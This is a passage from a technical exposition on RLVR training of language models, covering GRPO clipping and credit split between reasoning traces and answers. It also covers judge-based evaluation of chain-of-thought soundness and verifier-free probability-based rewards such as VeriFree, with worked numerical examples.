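An update is certain to raise p only if the approximate gain exceeds the last term. For a response of 1,000 tokens, D must be below about 0.00007 to keep that term below 0.01. When the gain is estimated from a finite group, the bound must also allow for sampling error.

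Clipping is a practical substitute for controlling D. A token in an accepted response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since sampling, often 20%, and a token in a rejected response stops once its probability has fallen by more than that limit. With a 20% limit, a token sampled at probability 0.50 in an accepted response stops contributing above 0.60, and one sampled at 0.01 stops above 0.012. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling if the sampling and training programs compute the same probabilities, because no token's probability has changed yet.

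Clipping does not restore the guarantee, because it only removes a token's own contribution to the update. It doesn't undo earlier changes, and updates from other tokens can still move the token's probability further. Even if every ratio stayed within 20% of 1, D could be as large as 0.1, and for 1,000 tokens the last term in the bound would be almost 20,000. The bound would then guarantee nothing, since p can never change by more than 1.

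Yoon and colleagues instead multiply each token's change by the ratios of the next few tokens. Including more ratios reduces the approximation error but increases the noise, and their bound on the noise grows exponentially with the number of ratios. With a suitable number, their method matched or outperformed GRPO on reasoning benchmarks.

The clipping limit also affects which parts of the base model's behaviour can change during training. *Sparse but Critical* compares two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with upper limits of 20% and 28%. Training with the higher limit changed the probabilities at more token positions, including more where the base model had been confident, but the largest individual changes were smaller.

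## Splitting the response into reasoning and final answer

A rule-based answer checker reads only the final answer, but the update also changes the probability of the reasoning that came before it. Whether training improves the reasoning depends on how much more likely the model is to answer correctly after good reasoning than after bad. Suppose again that the verifier makes no errors about final answers, so p = c.

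### A sum over reasoning traces

The model writes its reasoning trace z first and its final answer y second, so the probability of a response is π(z | x) × π(y | x, z). Adding up over every trace that could lead to the reference answer y* gives

p = Σ π(z | x) × π(y* | x, z)

If the verifier accepts several forms of the answer, such as 8/5 and 1.6, π(y* | x, z) stands for their total probability.

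Suppose the model writes three kinds of trace for the tank question. With probability 0.2 the trace is sound: it adds the rates 1/2 and 1/8. With probability 0.5 it is flawed, for example because it starts by averaging the two times. With probability 0.3 it is a guess with no real working. The right answer follows a sound trace 90% of the time (the model sometimes slips when it inverts 5/8), a flawed one 10% of the time and a guess 20% of the time. Then

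p = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.29

Dividing each term by 0.29 gives the shares among accepted responses, which are 0.62 for sound traces, 0.17 for flawed ones and 0.21 for guesses. So 38% of the responses that training rewards contain unsound reasoning.

### The two parts of the gradient

Each term of the sum is a product, so its gradient has two parts. With the same rule for logarithms as before,

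∇p = E[π(y* | x, z) ∇log π(z | x)] + E[π(y* | x, z) ∇log π(y* | x, z)]

where E averages over traces sampled from the model. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* writes the gradient in this form, and goes on to use the reference answer's probability as the reward in place of a sampled answer.

The first part treats π(y* | x, z) as the reward of a trace and moves probability toward traces that tend to yield the right answer. Subtracting the baseline p from this reward doesn't change the average of the first part, so a trace gains probability only if its chance of success is above p = 0.29. The second part makes the right answer more likely after each trace, without changing the probabilities of the traces themselves.

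We assign one logit to each kind of trace and another to the right answer after that kind of trace. The last two columns are the derivatives of p with respect to these logits, which measure how much each logit affects p.

| Trace | Probability | Chance of right answer | Share of accepted responses | Push on the trace | Push on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | +0.122 | +0.018 |
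| Flawed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | −0.095 | +0.045 |
| Guess | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.027 | +0.048 |

The trace part has a desirable effect. The answer part is less desirable because it mostly trains the model to write 8/5 after flawed traces and guesses, where the probability of that answer has more room to rise but the reasoning doesn't support it. At the start of training, the trace part accounts for 84% of the rise in p.

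Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, carry this division down to single tokens. Every token of a response gets the same weight in the update, so it may seem that outcome rewards can't tell a useful step from a useless one. But the update averages over many responses. Take all the ways in which a response could continue after a given token. Their average reward is the chance of success after that token, and the chance of success just before it is a valid baseline, since it doesn't depend on the token. On average, then, a token's weight is the change Δp that it makes to the chance of success, and

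∇p = E[Σ Δp ∇log π(token | everything before it)]

with the sum running over the tokens of a response. They show that GRPO with a large group credits tokens in the same way, apart from its usual weighting of questions.

In the tank example, a sound trace raises the chance of success from 0.29 to 0.90, so its credit is +0.61, and writing 8/5 afterwards adds +0.10. A guess lowers the chance from 0.29 to 0.20, so its credit is −0.09, but writing 8/5 after it adds +0.80. Both responses receive 0.71 in total.

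Pang and Wang measure the same progress in bits, as the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success after a token to the chance before it. They argue that outcome rewards favour methods that rule out many candidate answers per token. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs for which a given string function produces a given output. The model could work backwards through the function or list candidates. When they cut the response limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens, which should favour methods that make faster progress, the model worked backwards more often. But Δp measures progress toward an accepted answer regardless of how the model makes that progress, and in the tank example the largest single credit goes to a lucky answer.

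### The theorem of Wen and colleagues

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a condition under which training on final answers should improve the reasoning. Let v be the probability that the model writes a sound trace, a₁ the chance of a right answer after a sound trace, and a₀ the chance after an unsound one. Then p = v a₁ + (1−v) a₀. With p as the baseline, the average advantage of a response is

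- a₁ − p = (1−v)(a₁ − a₀) if its trace is sound
- a₀ − p = −v(a₁ − a₀) if its trace is unsound

If a₁ is larger than a₀, the first is positive and the second is negative. GRPO divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. Wen and colleagues conclude that every training update raises v.

For the tank question, v = 0.2, a₁ = 0.9 and a₀ = 0.11/0.80 = 0.14. The average advantage is 0.61 for a sound trace and −0.15 for an unsound one, or 1.34 and −0.34 after GRPO's division. Before that division, a single response gets +0.71 if its final answer is correct and −0.29 if it is incorrect, whether or not its trace is sound.

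The main premise is that a₁ exceeds a₀, which Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior because they expect pretraining to provide it. The premise is usually plausible, especially because they count a trace as correct only if its logic is accurate and leads to the true answer. But it can fail. Suppose the model has seen the tank question so often that it recalls 8/5 after a few vague sentences 95% of the time, but its full derivations end in a mistake 20% of the time. Then a₁ is 0.80 and a₀ is 0.95, and training discourages derivations. Wen and colleagues accept that such biases exist, and suspect that rewarded but faulty traces explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

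The proof applies to any way of dividing traces into two groups, not just sound and unsound, and the group with the higher success rate gets the positive average advantage. In their 2025 preprint, Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why responses grow longer during training. Barzilai and colleagues place the same condition on single operations, requiring that success be more likely with the operation than without it.

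Wen and colleagues also assume a large group of samples with mixed verdicts, but the group's size does not affect the sign of a sound trace's average GRPO advantage. The other responses in the group are independent of that trace, so its average advantage is exactly (a₁ − p) × h′(p), where h′(p) is the positive weight that Davis and Recht derive for any group of more than one response.

### From a positive advantage to more sound reasoning

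The last step of the proof, from a positive average advantage to a rising v, is the weakest. It is exact for multiplicative updates, which reweight the current policy by exp(η × reward) in the way that the optimum with a KL penalty reweights the base model. The new probability of a sound trace is

v(new) = v × (1 + a₁(exp(η) − 1)) / (1 + p(exp(η) − 1))

This exceeds v whenever a₁ exceeds p, however large the step η is.

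Updates of this form come from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the multiplicative rule for a policy with a separate logit for every action. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this rule matches the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which each type's share grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the average. In this case, the equation is dv/dt = v(a₁ − p).

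Developers train language models with ordinary gradients, usually rescaled by an optimiser, which follow a different path. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that plain gradient ascent on logits resembles the replicator equation but doesn't exactly match it. Plain gradient ascent favours options that are already common, as with the two correct texts in the earlier example.

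This bias can reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose the tank question has only one sound trace, with probability 0.05 and success rate 0.9. A common shortcut has probability 0.45 and success rate 0.5, and ten bad traces each have probability 0.05 and success rate 0.04. Again p is 0.29, and a₁ (0.90) is far above a₀ (0.26). A plain gradient step of size 1 on the trace logits raises the shortcut's logit by 0.094 and the sound trace's by only 0.031. As a result, the shortcut's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.476, while the sound trace's falls from 0.0500 to 0.0496. A multiplicative update with η = 1 would have raised the sound trace's probability to 0.085.

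In a neural network, traces also share parameters, so an update that makes one trace more likely can raise or lower the probability of others in ways that neither calculation accounts for.

a₁ and a₀ can also change as v rises. Wen and colleagues expect training to remove spurious associations, raising a₁, lowering a₀ and so widening the gap between them. The answer part of the gradient counteracts the fall in a₀, because it raises the chance of a right answer after unsound traces too. The next table shows the results of different updates on the same three kinds of trace, each continued until p reaches 0.90. In the last row, the answer logits respond ten times as strongly as the trace logits, as they might if a few answer tokens are easier to learn than a long derivation.

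| Update | Probability of a sound trace, v | Right answers after unsound traces, a₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Multiplicative | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient, faster answers | 0.34 | 0.87 |

All three models answer the tank question correctly 90% of the time, and v has risen in all three, as the theorem implies. But in the last one, two thirds of the traces are still unsound. As p approaches 1, the advantages shrink to zero, so training stops replacing the remaining unsound traces. Under multiplicative updates, v stops rising at 0.62, the share of sound traces among accepted responses at the start.

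### How often accepted answers have sound reasoning

To measure v or a₁ on real questions, someone has to decide which traces are sound. Researchers mostly leave this to another language model.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning in responses from three models before any further training. It marked the reasoning as flawed in 20% to 40% of the responses with correct answers. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

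This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the share of sound traces among all responses. Multiplicative updates raise that share but don't change the share among correct answers, as in the earlier example of lucky answers. Ding and colleagues' result is what one would expect if training mostly suppressed wrong answers and did little to favor sound reasoning among the correct ones.

Wen and colleagues saw more improvement when they reproduced the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B with about 17,000 mathematics problems. According to their judge, the share of sound traces among correct answers rose from the first 20 steps onward. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but the median share of sound traces among those correct answers was only about 0.7. When every answer in a group was correct, the reward could not reduce the remaining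 unsound traces any further. Wen and colleagues also report in the preprint that accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning on questions that the base model had failed in all of 64 attempts.

They also introduced a measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace. It is pass@k, except that an attempt succeeds only if the final answer is correct and a judge approves the trace. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which assessed each trace three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require approval in at least one assessment, in most, or in all three.

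Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a public model that other researchers had trained from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, which is the pattern behind the dispute over whether training only sharpens the base model. Under the stricter CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B also showed no clear advantage over its base model on CoT-Pass@K at large K. That base model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and Wen and colleagues suspect that it had little left to gain.

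### Can the judge tell?

These results are only as reliable as the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested it and two larger models with the prompt Wen and colleagues had used. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and used automatic text edits to introduce errors into copies. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the working but not the final answer. Another changed only the final answer. A third replaced the right answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared, so that the trace seemed to support it. The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

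| Version of the solution | Judge of Wen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number in the working changed | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Wrong answer throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

None of the judges detected the changed number. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The two larger judges penalized a wrong final answer heavily, but they penalized it less when the trace agreed with it, even though that version contains more errors. CoT-Pass@K uses the judge only when the final answer is correct, and all three judges were worst at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning in those cases.

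A single altered number may look like a typing error, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each one affected later steps. The errors that Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand were much cruder; in one, the base model treated a rhombus as a square. Leniency alone also doesn't explain why the base model stayed behind on AIME, since a lenient judge would tend to help it at large K by approving some of its lucky answers. The more serious worry is that the judge may reject the base model's traces for being short or untidy. The audit can't rule this out, because its solutions came from newer models that write long traces.

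The measure also seems to be becoming less useful. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, Taşaltı and colleagues found that pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 points on average for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judge approved 62% of the older models' correct answers and 95% of the newer ones'. Newer models may reason better, or they may just write traces that judges are more likely to approve.

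Some evidence about reasoning quality doesn't depend on a judge. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on traces from different stages of training, and the later the traces, the better the resulting model did on AIME problems. With traces from the fully trained model, it almost matched the fully trained model's pass@1. Even among traces that the judge had marked as faulty, later ones produced better models. This shows that the later traces contained more useful content, though useful traces can still contain invalid steps.

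Ding and colleagues offer a different test. In a trial run, they gave a correct answer the same negative reward as a wrong one if Qwen3-32B found its reasoning flawed. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME than a model trained on answers alone. A judge whose verdicts were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning would be unlikely to produce that gain. Their final method penalizes flawed reasoning less early in training. A correct answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong answer earns −1. A reward of 0 is therefore above average while most answers are wrong and below average once most are right.

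We can estimate π(y* | x, z) directly by keeping the trace and resampling the ending. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) does nearly this with two 30-billion-parameter models, keeping the first 90% of the reasoning in a response and having the model finish it again. Some continuations of correct responses were wrong, and the paper identifies short correct responses as uncertain, although training rewards them in full. Some continuations of wrong responses were right, so training also penalises reasoning that could have led to a correct answer.

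### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace can be sound and still have no effect on the answer, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after each token and has the model answer immediately. It compares the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. CIR is the average divergence over all cutoff points. If the model gives 8/5 a probability of 0.9 before any reasoning, and the probability stays at 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0.

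The second, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and have another model, GPT-4o mini, work it out twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts agree and 0 if they don't.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, the puzzle collection mentioned earlier, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. In a geometry task, the traces came to contain concrete calculations that the answer relied on. In a task about transforming matrices, the traces shrank to vague plans even though accuracy improved.

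The factorisation shows how this can happen. If the chance of a right answer, π(y* | x, z), is the same value p after every trace, then every trace has an average advantage of zero and the trace part of the gradient disappears. The theorem's premise also fails, because a₁ equals a₀. All the improvement then comes from the answer part, and the reasoning can drift without affecting the reward.

Yu and colleagues checked this by training the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

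Because CIR averages over all cutting points, it gives a low score to a trace with the answer in its first few lines and a long check after them, even if those first lines were essential. The comparison with direct answers doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion. The main results also come from a small model on puzzles that it can often solve without written reasoning, so they don't show that a large model could do competition mathematics that way. But they do refute the general claim that rewarding correct answers makes a model rely on the reasoning it writes.

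Pang and Wang found a related sign in their string-function model. A simple classifier could use the network's internal state at the very start of the reasoning to predict whether the model would work backwards or list candidates. The model had not yet analysed the function, so the choice of method came before the reasoning that might have justified it. When they mixed in problems with exactly one solution, the classifier could detect the choice only after the model had analysed the function.

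Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise CIR and SR. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both, without reducing accuracy or requiring traces from a stronger model. However, neither one measures whether the reasoning is valid, so a trace that averages 2 and 8 and leads the model to answer "5 hours" could score well on both.

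## The reference answer and its probability as a reward

Whether training makes a trace z more likely depends on the probability that z leads to the reference answer y*, π(y* | x, z). Ordinary RLVR never computes this probability. But a language model assigns a probability to any text, so when the reference answer is a fixed string, training can use π(y* | x, z) as the reward instead of a verifier's verdict.

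### What the reference answer decides

For most mathematics questions, the reference answer determines which responses the verifier accepts. If the reference is 8/5, exact string matching rejects 1.6, while an equivalence check accepts it.

Other questions, such as a request for any prime number above 100 or for a proof, have many valid answers that are not equivalent. The stored answer is only one of them, so a verifier that compares responses with it rejects most of the valid answers, even if its equivalence check is perfect.

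### Replacing the verdict with a probability

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* calls its method VeriFree. The model writes a reasoning trace z for a question x, and the training program appends the reference answer y*. One pass through the network then gives the reward, π(y* | x, z), which is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer given the question and the trace.

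Suppose y* is the only string that counts as correct. After a given trace, a sampled answer matches y* with probability π(y* | x, z) and earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0. The average reward of the trace is therefore

E[R | z] = π(y* | x, z)

Averaging over traces gives p, so VeriFree and an exact-match verifier have the same objective. Their gradient estimates also agree on average. With a verifier, one sampled response contributes R × (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z)). This is zero unless y is y*, so its average over the possible answers is

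π(y* | x, z) × (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y* | x, z))

This is exactly what VeriFree computes for the trace.

VeriFree's estimate is also less noisy. The variance of the verifier-based estimate, G, has two parts:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | z)] + Var(E[G | z])

The first part is noise from sampling the answer, and the second is noise from sampling the trace. VeriFree's estimate is E[G | z], so it has only the second part. This step is Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces an estimate with its average given part of the data. Doing so keeps the mean and never increases the variance.

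In the earlier example, sound traces, flawed traces and guesses lead to the right answer 90%, 10% and 20% of the time. If the model always writes the right answer as 8/5, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206. Sampling the answer accounts for 0.111 of this and sampling the trace for 0.095. With VeriFree only the 0.095 remains, so 16 traces give as precise an estimate of p as about 35 verdicts. The advantage would vanish if every trace determined its answer, because the probability would then always be 0 or 1, like a verdict.

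Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only for text that the model sampled. The model did not sample the reference answer y*, so subtracting a baseline from its weight would bias the update. VeriFree therefore subtracts the mean reward of the other traces from the trace's weight only, and leaves the answer's weight at π(y* | x, z). Without any baseline, accuracy ended more than 3 points lower.

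Appending the answer can also produce tokens that the model would not have written there, because a tokeniser may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with the characters after it. VeriFree avoids this by ending the trace just before the tag's last character. A version that ended the trace after the whole tag was unstable.

The paper compares VeriFree with a verifier by training Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The verifier is the 1.5-billion-parameter model described in the background section. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two multiple-choice tests that cover many fields.

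| Model size | MMLU-Pro: base | Verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: base | Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Training with VeriFree worked about as well as training with the verifier, or slightly better. The verifier runs also penalised bad formatting and answers whose length differed from the reference's, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of replacing the verifier. The training questions also suited VeriFree, because the paper kept only those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Short answers have fewer alternative wordings, so the assumption that only one string is correct is closer to true.

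### When the reference is 8/5 and the model writes 1.6

Now suppose the model sometimes works in decimals. It adds 0.5 and 0.125, divides 1 by 0.625 and usually ends with 1.6. These traces make up a quarter of the sound ones. As in the background section, p is 0.29 if both forms count as correct and 0.25 if only 8/5 does.

| Trace | Probability | Chance of 8/5 | Chance of 1.6 | Advantage if both count | Advantage if only 8/5 counts |
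|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in fractions | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.61 | +0.65 |
| Sound, in decimals | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.61 | −0.15 |
| Flawed | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

A correct derivation in decimals gets the same advantage as a flawed trace, and a lower one than a guess. The answer part of the gradient counteracts this by training the model to write 8/5 after decimal traces too. If the model learns the preferred form quickly, it may keep the decimal method. An exact-match verifier would have the same effect on average. Gupta and Joshi therefore describe VeriFree as replacing the wrongful acceptances of a model-based judge with the wrongful rejections of exact matching.

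The VeriFree paper tested how much this matters in mathematics. A stronger model answered the 12,000 training problems of the MATH dataset, and Math-Verify picked out the answers equivalent to the reference. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with these extra forms improved its results only slightly. The benefit could be larger for answers written in ordinary sentences, since mathematical answers have fairly standard forms.

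If a question has a short, known list of correct forms, the program can add up their probabilities, but this takes a lot of computation when the list is long. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the total, P, when there are K correct forms. One is to pick a form at random and multiply its probability by K. The other is to sample an answer from the model and check whether it is correct. Both are right on average. The first has its largest variance, (K − 1)P², when the model puts all of P on one form, so that the estimate is KP with probability 1/K and 0 otherwise. The second always has variance P(1 − P), so sampling has the lower worst-case variance when P is above 1/K.

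After a decimal trace, K is 2 and P is 0.9. Picking a form at random gives either 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 or 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, with a variance of 0.49, whereas sampling an answer has a variance of only 0.09. VeriFree's variance advantage depends on having only one correct string. When there are several, checking a sampled answer can be better, which again requires a verifier.

### Bounds on the log-probability

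Several methods start from log p rather than p. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, treat the trace as a hidden variable and apply Jensen's inequality:

log p = log E[π(y* | x, z)] ≥ E[log π(y* | x, z)]

They maximise the right-hand side because samples give an unbiased estimate of its gradient but not of the gradient of log p. In the earlier example with three kinds of trace and a single correct string, log p is −1.24 and the bound is 0.2 log 0.9 + 0.5 log 0.1 + 0.3 log 0.2 = −1.66. The gap of 0.42 is the KL divergence of the model's traces from the mix of traces among its accepted responses. The gap is zero only when every trace gives the correct answer the same probability.

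The gradient of the bound is

E[log π(y* | x, z) ∇log π(z | x)] + E[∇log π(y* | x, z)]

The reward for a trace is now the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, and the reference answer has a weight of 1 after every trace. VeriFree instead weights the answer by π(y* | x, z), which is small when the trace leads to a different answer. The VeriFree paper gives the example of a trace that ends with 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. With a weight of 1, training still pushes the model to write 6 after this trace, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning.

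The table compares the gradient of the bound with the gradient of log p, which is VeriFree's gradient divided by p. As before, each kind of trace has one logit, and the right answer has one logit after each kind.

| Trace | Push on the trace, log p | Push on the trace, bound | Push on the answer, log p | Push on the answer, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.42 | +0.31 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Flawed | −0.33 | −0.32 | +0.16 | +0.45 |
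| Guess | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.24 |

The bound pushes up the probability of the right answer after flawed traces almost three times as strongly as log p does. It also makes guesses slightly more likely, although they succeed only 20% of the time, below the 29% average, because the logarithm penalises flawed traces so heavily that a guess scores above average.

Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by taking the logarithm of the mean probability over n traces, which moves the bound toward log p as n grows. For the tank question, the bound rises from −1.66 with one trace to −1.50 with two. The estimate of the trace part tends to get noisier as n increases, but they found that training on the tighter bound generally produced better models.

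They report that their method matches RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. On written proofs, which no simple program can check, it did better than supervised fine-tuning. They measured this by the likelihood of the reference proofs, which is close to what the method trains for, so the result doesn't show that the model's own proofs were more often valid.

LaTRO, a related method from 2024, also gives the reference answer full weight. It compares the trace's probability under the current model with its probability under a fixed earlier model, and subtracts the logarithm of that ratio from the trace's reward. This works like a KL penalty on the reasoning.

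### Writing the trace with the answer in view

On a hard question, few of the model's own traces make the reference answer likely. The traces can come from another distribution q instead, such as a model that sees the answer while it writes the reasoning. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) before applying Jensen's inequality gives

log p ≥ E_q[log π(y* | x, z)] − KL(q ‖ π(z | x))

The first term rewards traces that make the answer likely, and the second penalises traces that the model would not write without seeing the answer. If q is the model's own distribution of traces, the penalty is zero and the bound is the same as that of Tang and colleagues. If q is the distribution of traces among accepted responses, the two sides of the bound are equal.

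Zhou and colleagues train a separate model as q and give it the answer as a hint. The model may copy the answer into the trace, which makes y* very likely but teaches nothing about solving the problem. To discourage this, they train q on traces written without a hint, weighted by how often each leads to a correct answer. They then use q to write new traces for about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and fine-tune the final model on a selection of these together with the original solutions. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 55.7%, compared with 51.4% for fine-tuning on the original solutions alone and 48.2% for the method without the hint. The experiment used supervised training on a fixed set of traces, so it shows that answer hints can produce useful reasoning, but not how they work in an RLVR loop.

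*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer as a hint during reinforcement learning. In its method, CoVRL, the model writes about half the traces from the question alone and half with the answer in view, and training applies to the average of the two distributions. Showing the answer for 90% of traces worked better than showing it for 10%, but an even split worked best, presumably because users ask questions without supplying the answer.

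They also compared six methods that need no verifier, using each to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same non-mathematical questions with the same GRPO settings. RAVR, one of the six, also samples reasoning traces with the answer included in the model's input.

| Method | MMLU-Pro | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| LaTRO | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Bound of Tang and colleagues | 42.7 | 46.5 |
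| VeriFree | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| RAVR | 44.5 | 47.8 |
| RLPR | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| CoVRL | 46.5 | 50.2 |

VeriFree leads the bound of Tang and colleagues by only 0.6 points, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the bound scored higher, 31.6% against 28.9%. If full weight on the answer seriously damaged reasoning, the difference should be larger. Wen, Lou and colleagues still guard against such damage by applying the answer term only after traces with above-average reward. Their comparison has no verifier baseline, so it can't show whether any of these methods beats RLVR.

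### When the probability is too small or too uniform

Hard questions remain difficult to learn from when the reward is the reference answer's probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that VeriFree learns nothing when this probability is almost zero. If one trace gives the answer a probability of 0.001 and another 0.0001, VeriFree's rewards differ by only 0.0009, whereas the logarithms differ by 2.3. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses a log-likelihood reward because verdicts are sparse. It replaces the model's boxed answer with the correct one and measures how likely that answer is after the model's reasoning. This reward can differ between the responses in a group even if a verifier would reject them all.

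Long references have the same problem. A reference of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore considers log-probabilities more practical for long answers. *NOVER* (2025) uses the perplexity of the reference, which adjusts for length, and bases the reward on how each trace ranks within its group. It needs only ordinary fine-tuning data, and its models outperformed a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 7.7%.

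*RLPR* (2025) rewards the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, so one unexpected word no longer brings the reward close to zero. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, with answers labeled by humans, this score is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. The same figure is 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one (ties count as half).

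The mean of the token probabilities isn't the probability of the whole answer, so the proof that VeriFree maximises p doesn't carry over. Suppose the answer 8/5 consists of the tokens "8", "/" and "5", and the last two are certain once the 8 is in place. A sound trace gives the 8 a probability of 0.9 and a flawed one 0.1. The products are 0.9 and 0.1, but the means are 0.97 and 0.70. Most of the flawed trace's reward comes from tokens that required no reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

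Long traces cause a different problem. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that as traces grow longer, the probability of the reference answer often settles into a narrow range, so nearly every trace earns the same reward. GRPO divides the tiny differences that remain by a tiny standard deviation. If half the rewards in a group are 0.970 and half are 0.972, the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers were right and half wrong. A method that accounts for this concentration outperformed the best earlier verifier-free method by up to 4.0% on six of seven benchmarks. Reasoning models now write very long traces, so this problem may limit probability rewards more than the choice between p and log p does.

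### Reference solutions as prefixes

Some datasets store a complete solution with each question. When the model fails every attempt, we can train it directly on that solution, but the solution may be very unlike anything the model would write. In the earlier twelve-text example, training on a correct but rare text from an outdated model lowered p.

Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, give the model only the beginning of the reference solution and let it continue. They train on the result if the verifier accepts it, and on the full reference otherwise. The training text is correct if both the reference and the verifier are correct.

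They measure how far these texts are from the ideal ones, which are the model's own correct responses. Write r for the reference solution and h for the part that the model sees. Let d be the probability that the model continues h to a correct response other than r, and let S be −log of the probability that it would write the rest of r itself. Let Q be the distribution of the texts used for training and ν that of the model's own correct responses. Their theorem gives the divergence exactly:

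KL(Q ‖ ν) = log(p/π(r)) − dS + (1 − d) log(1 − d)

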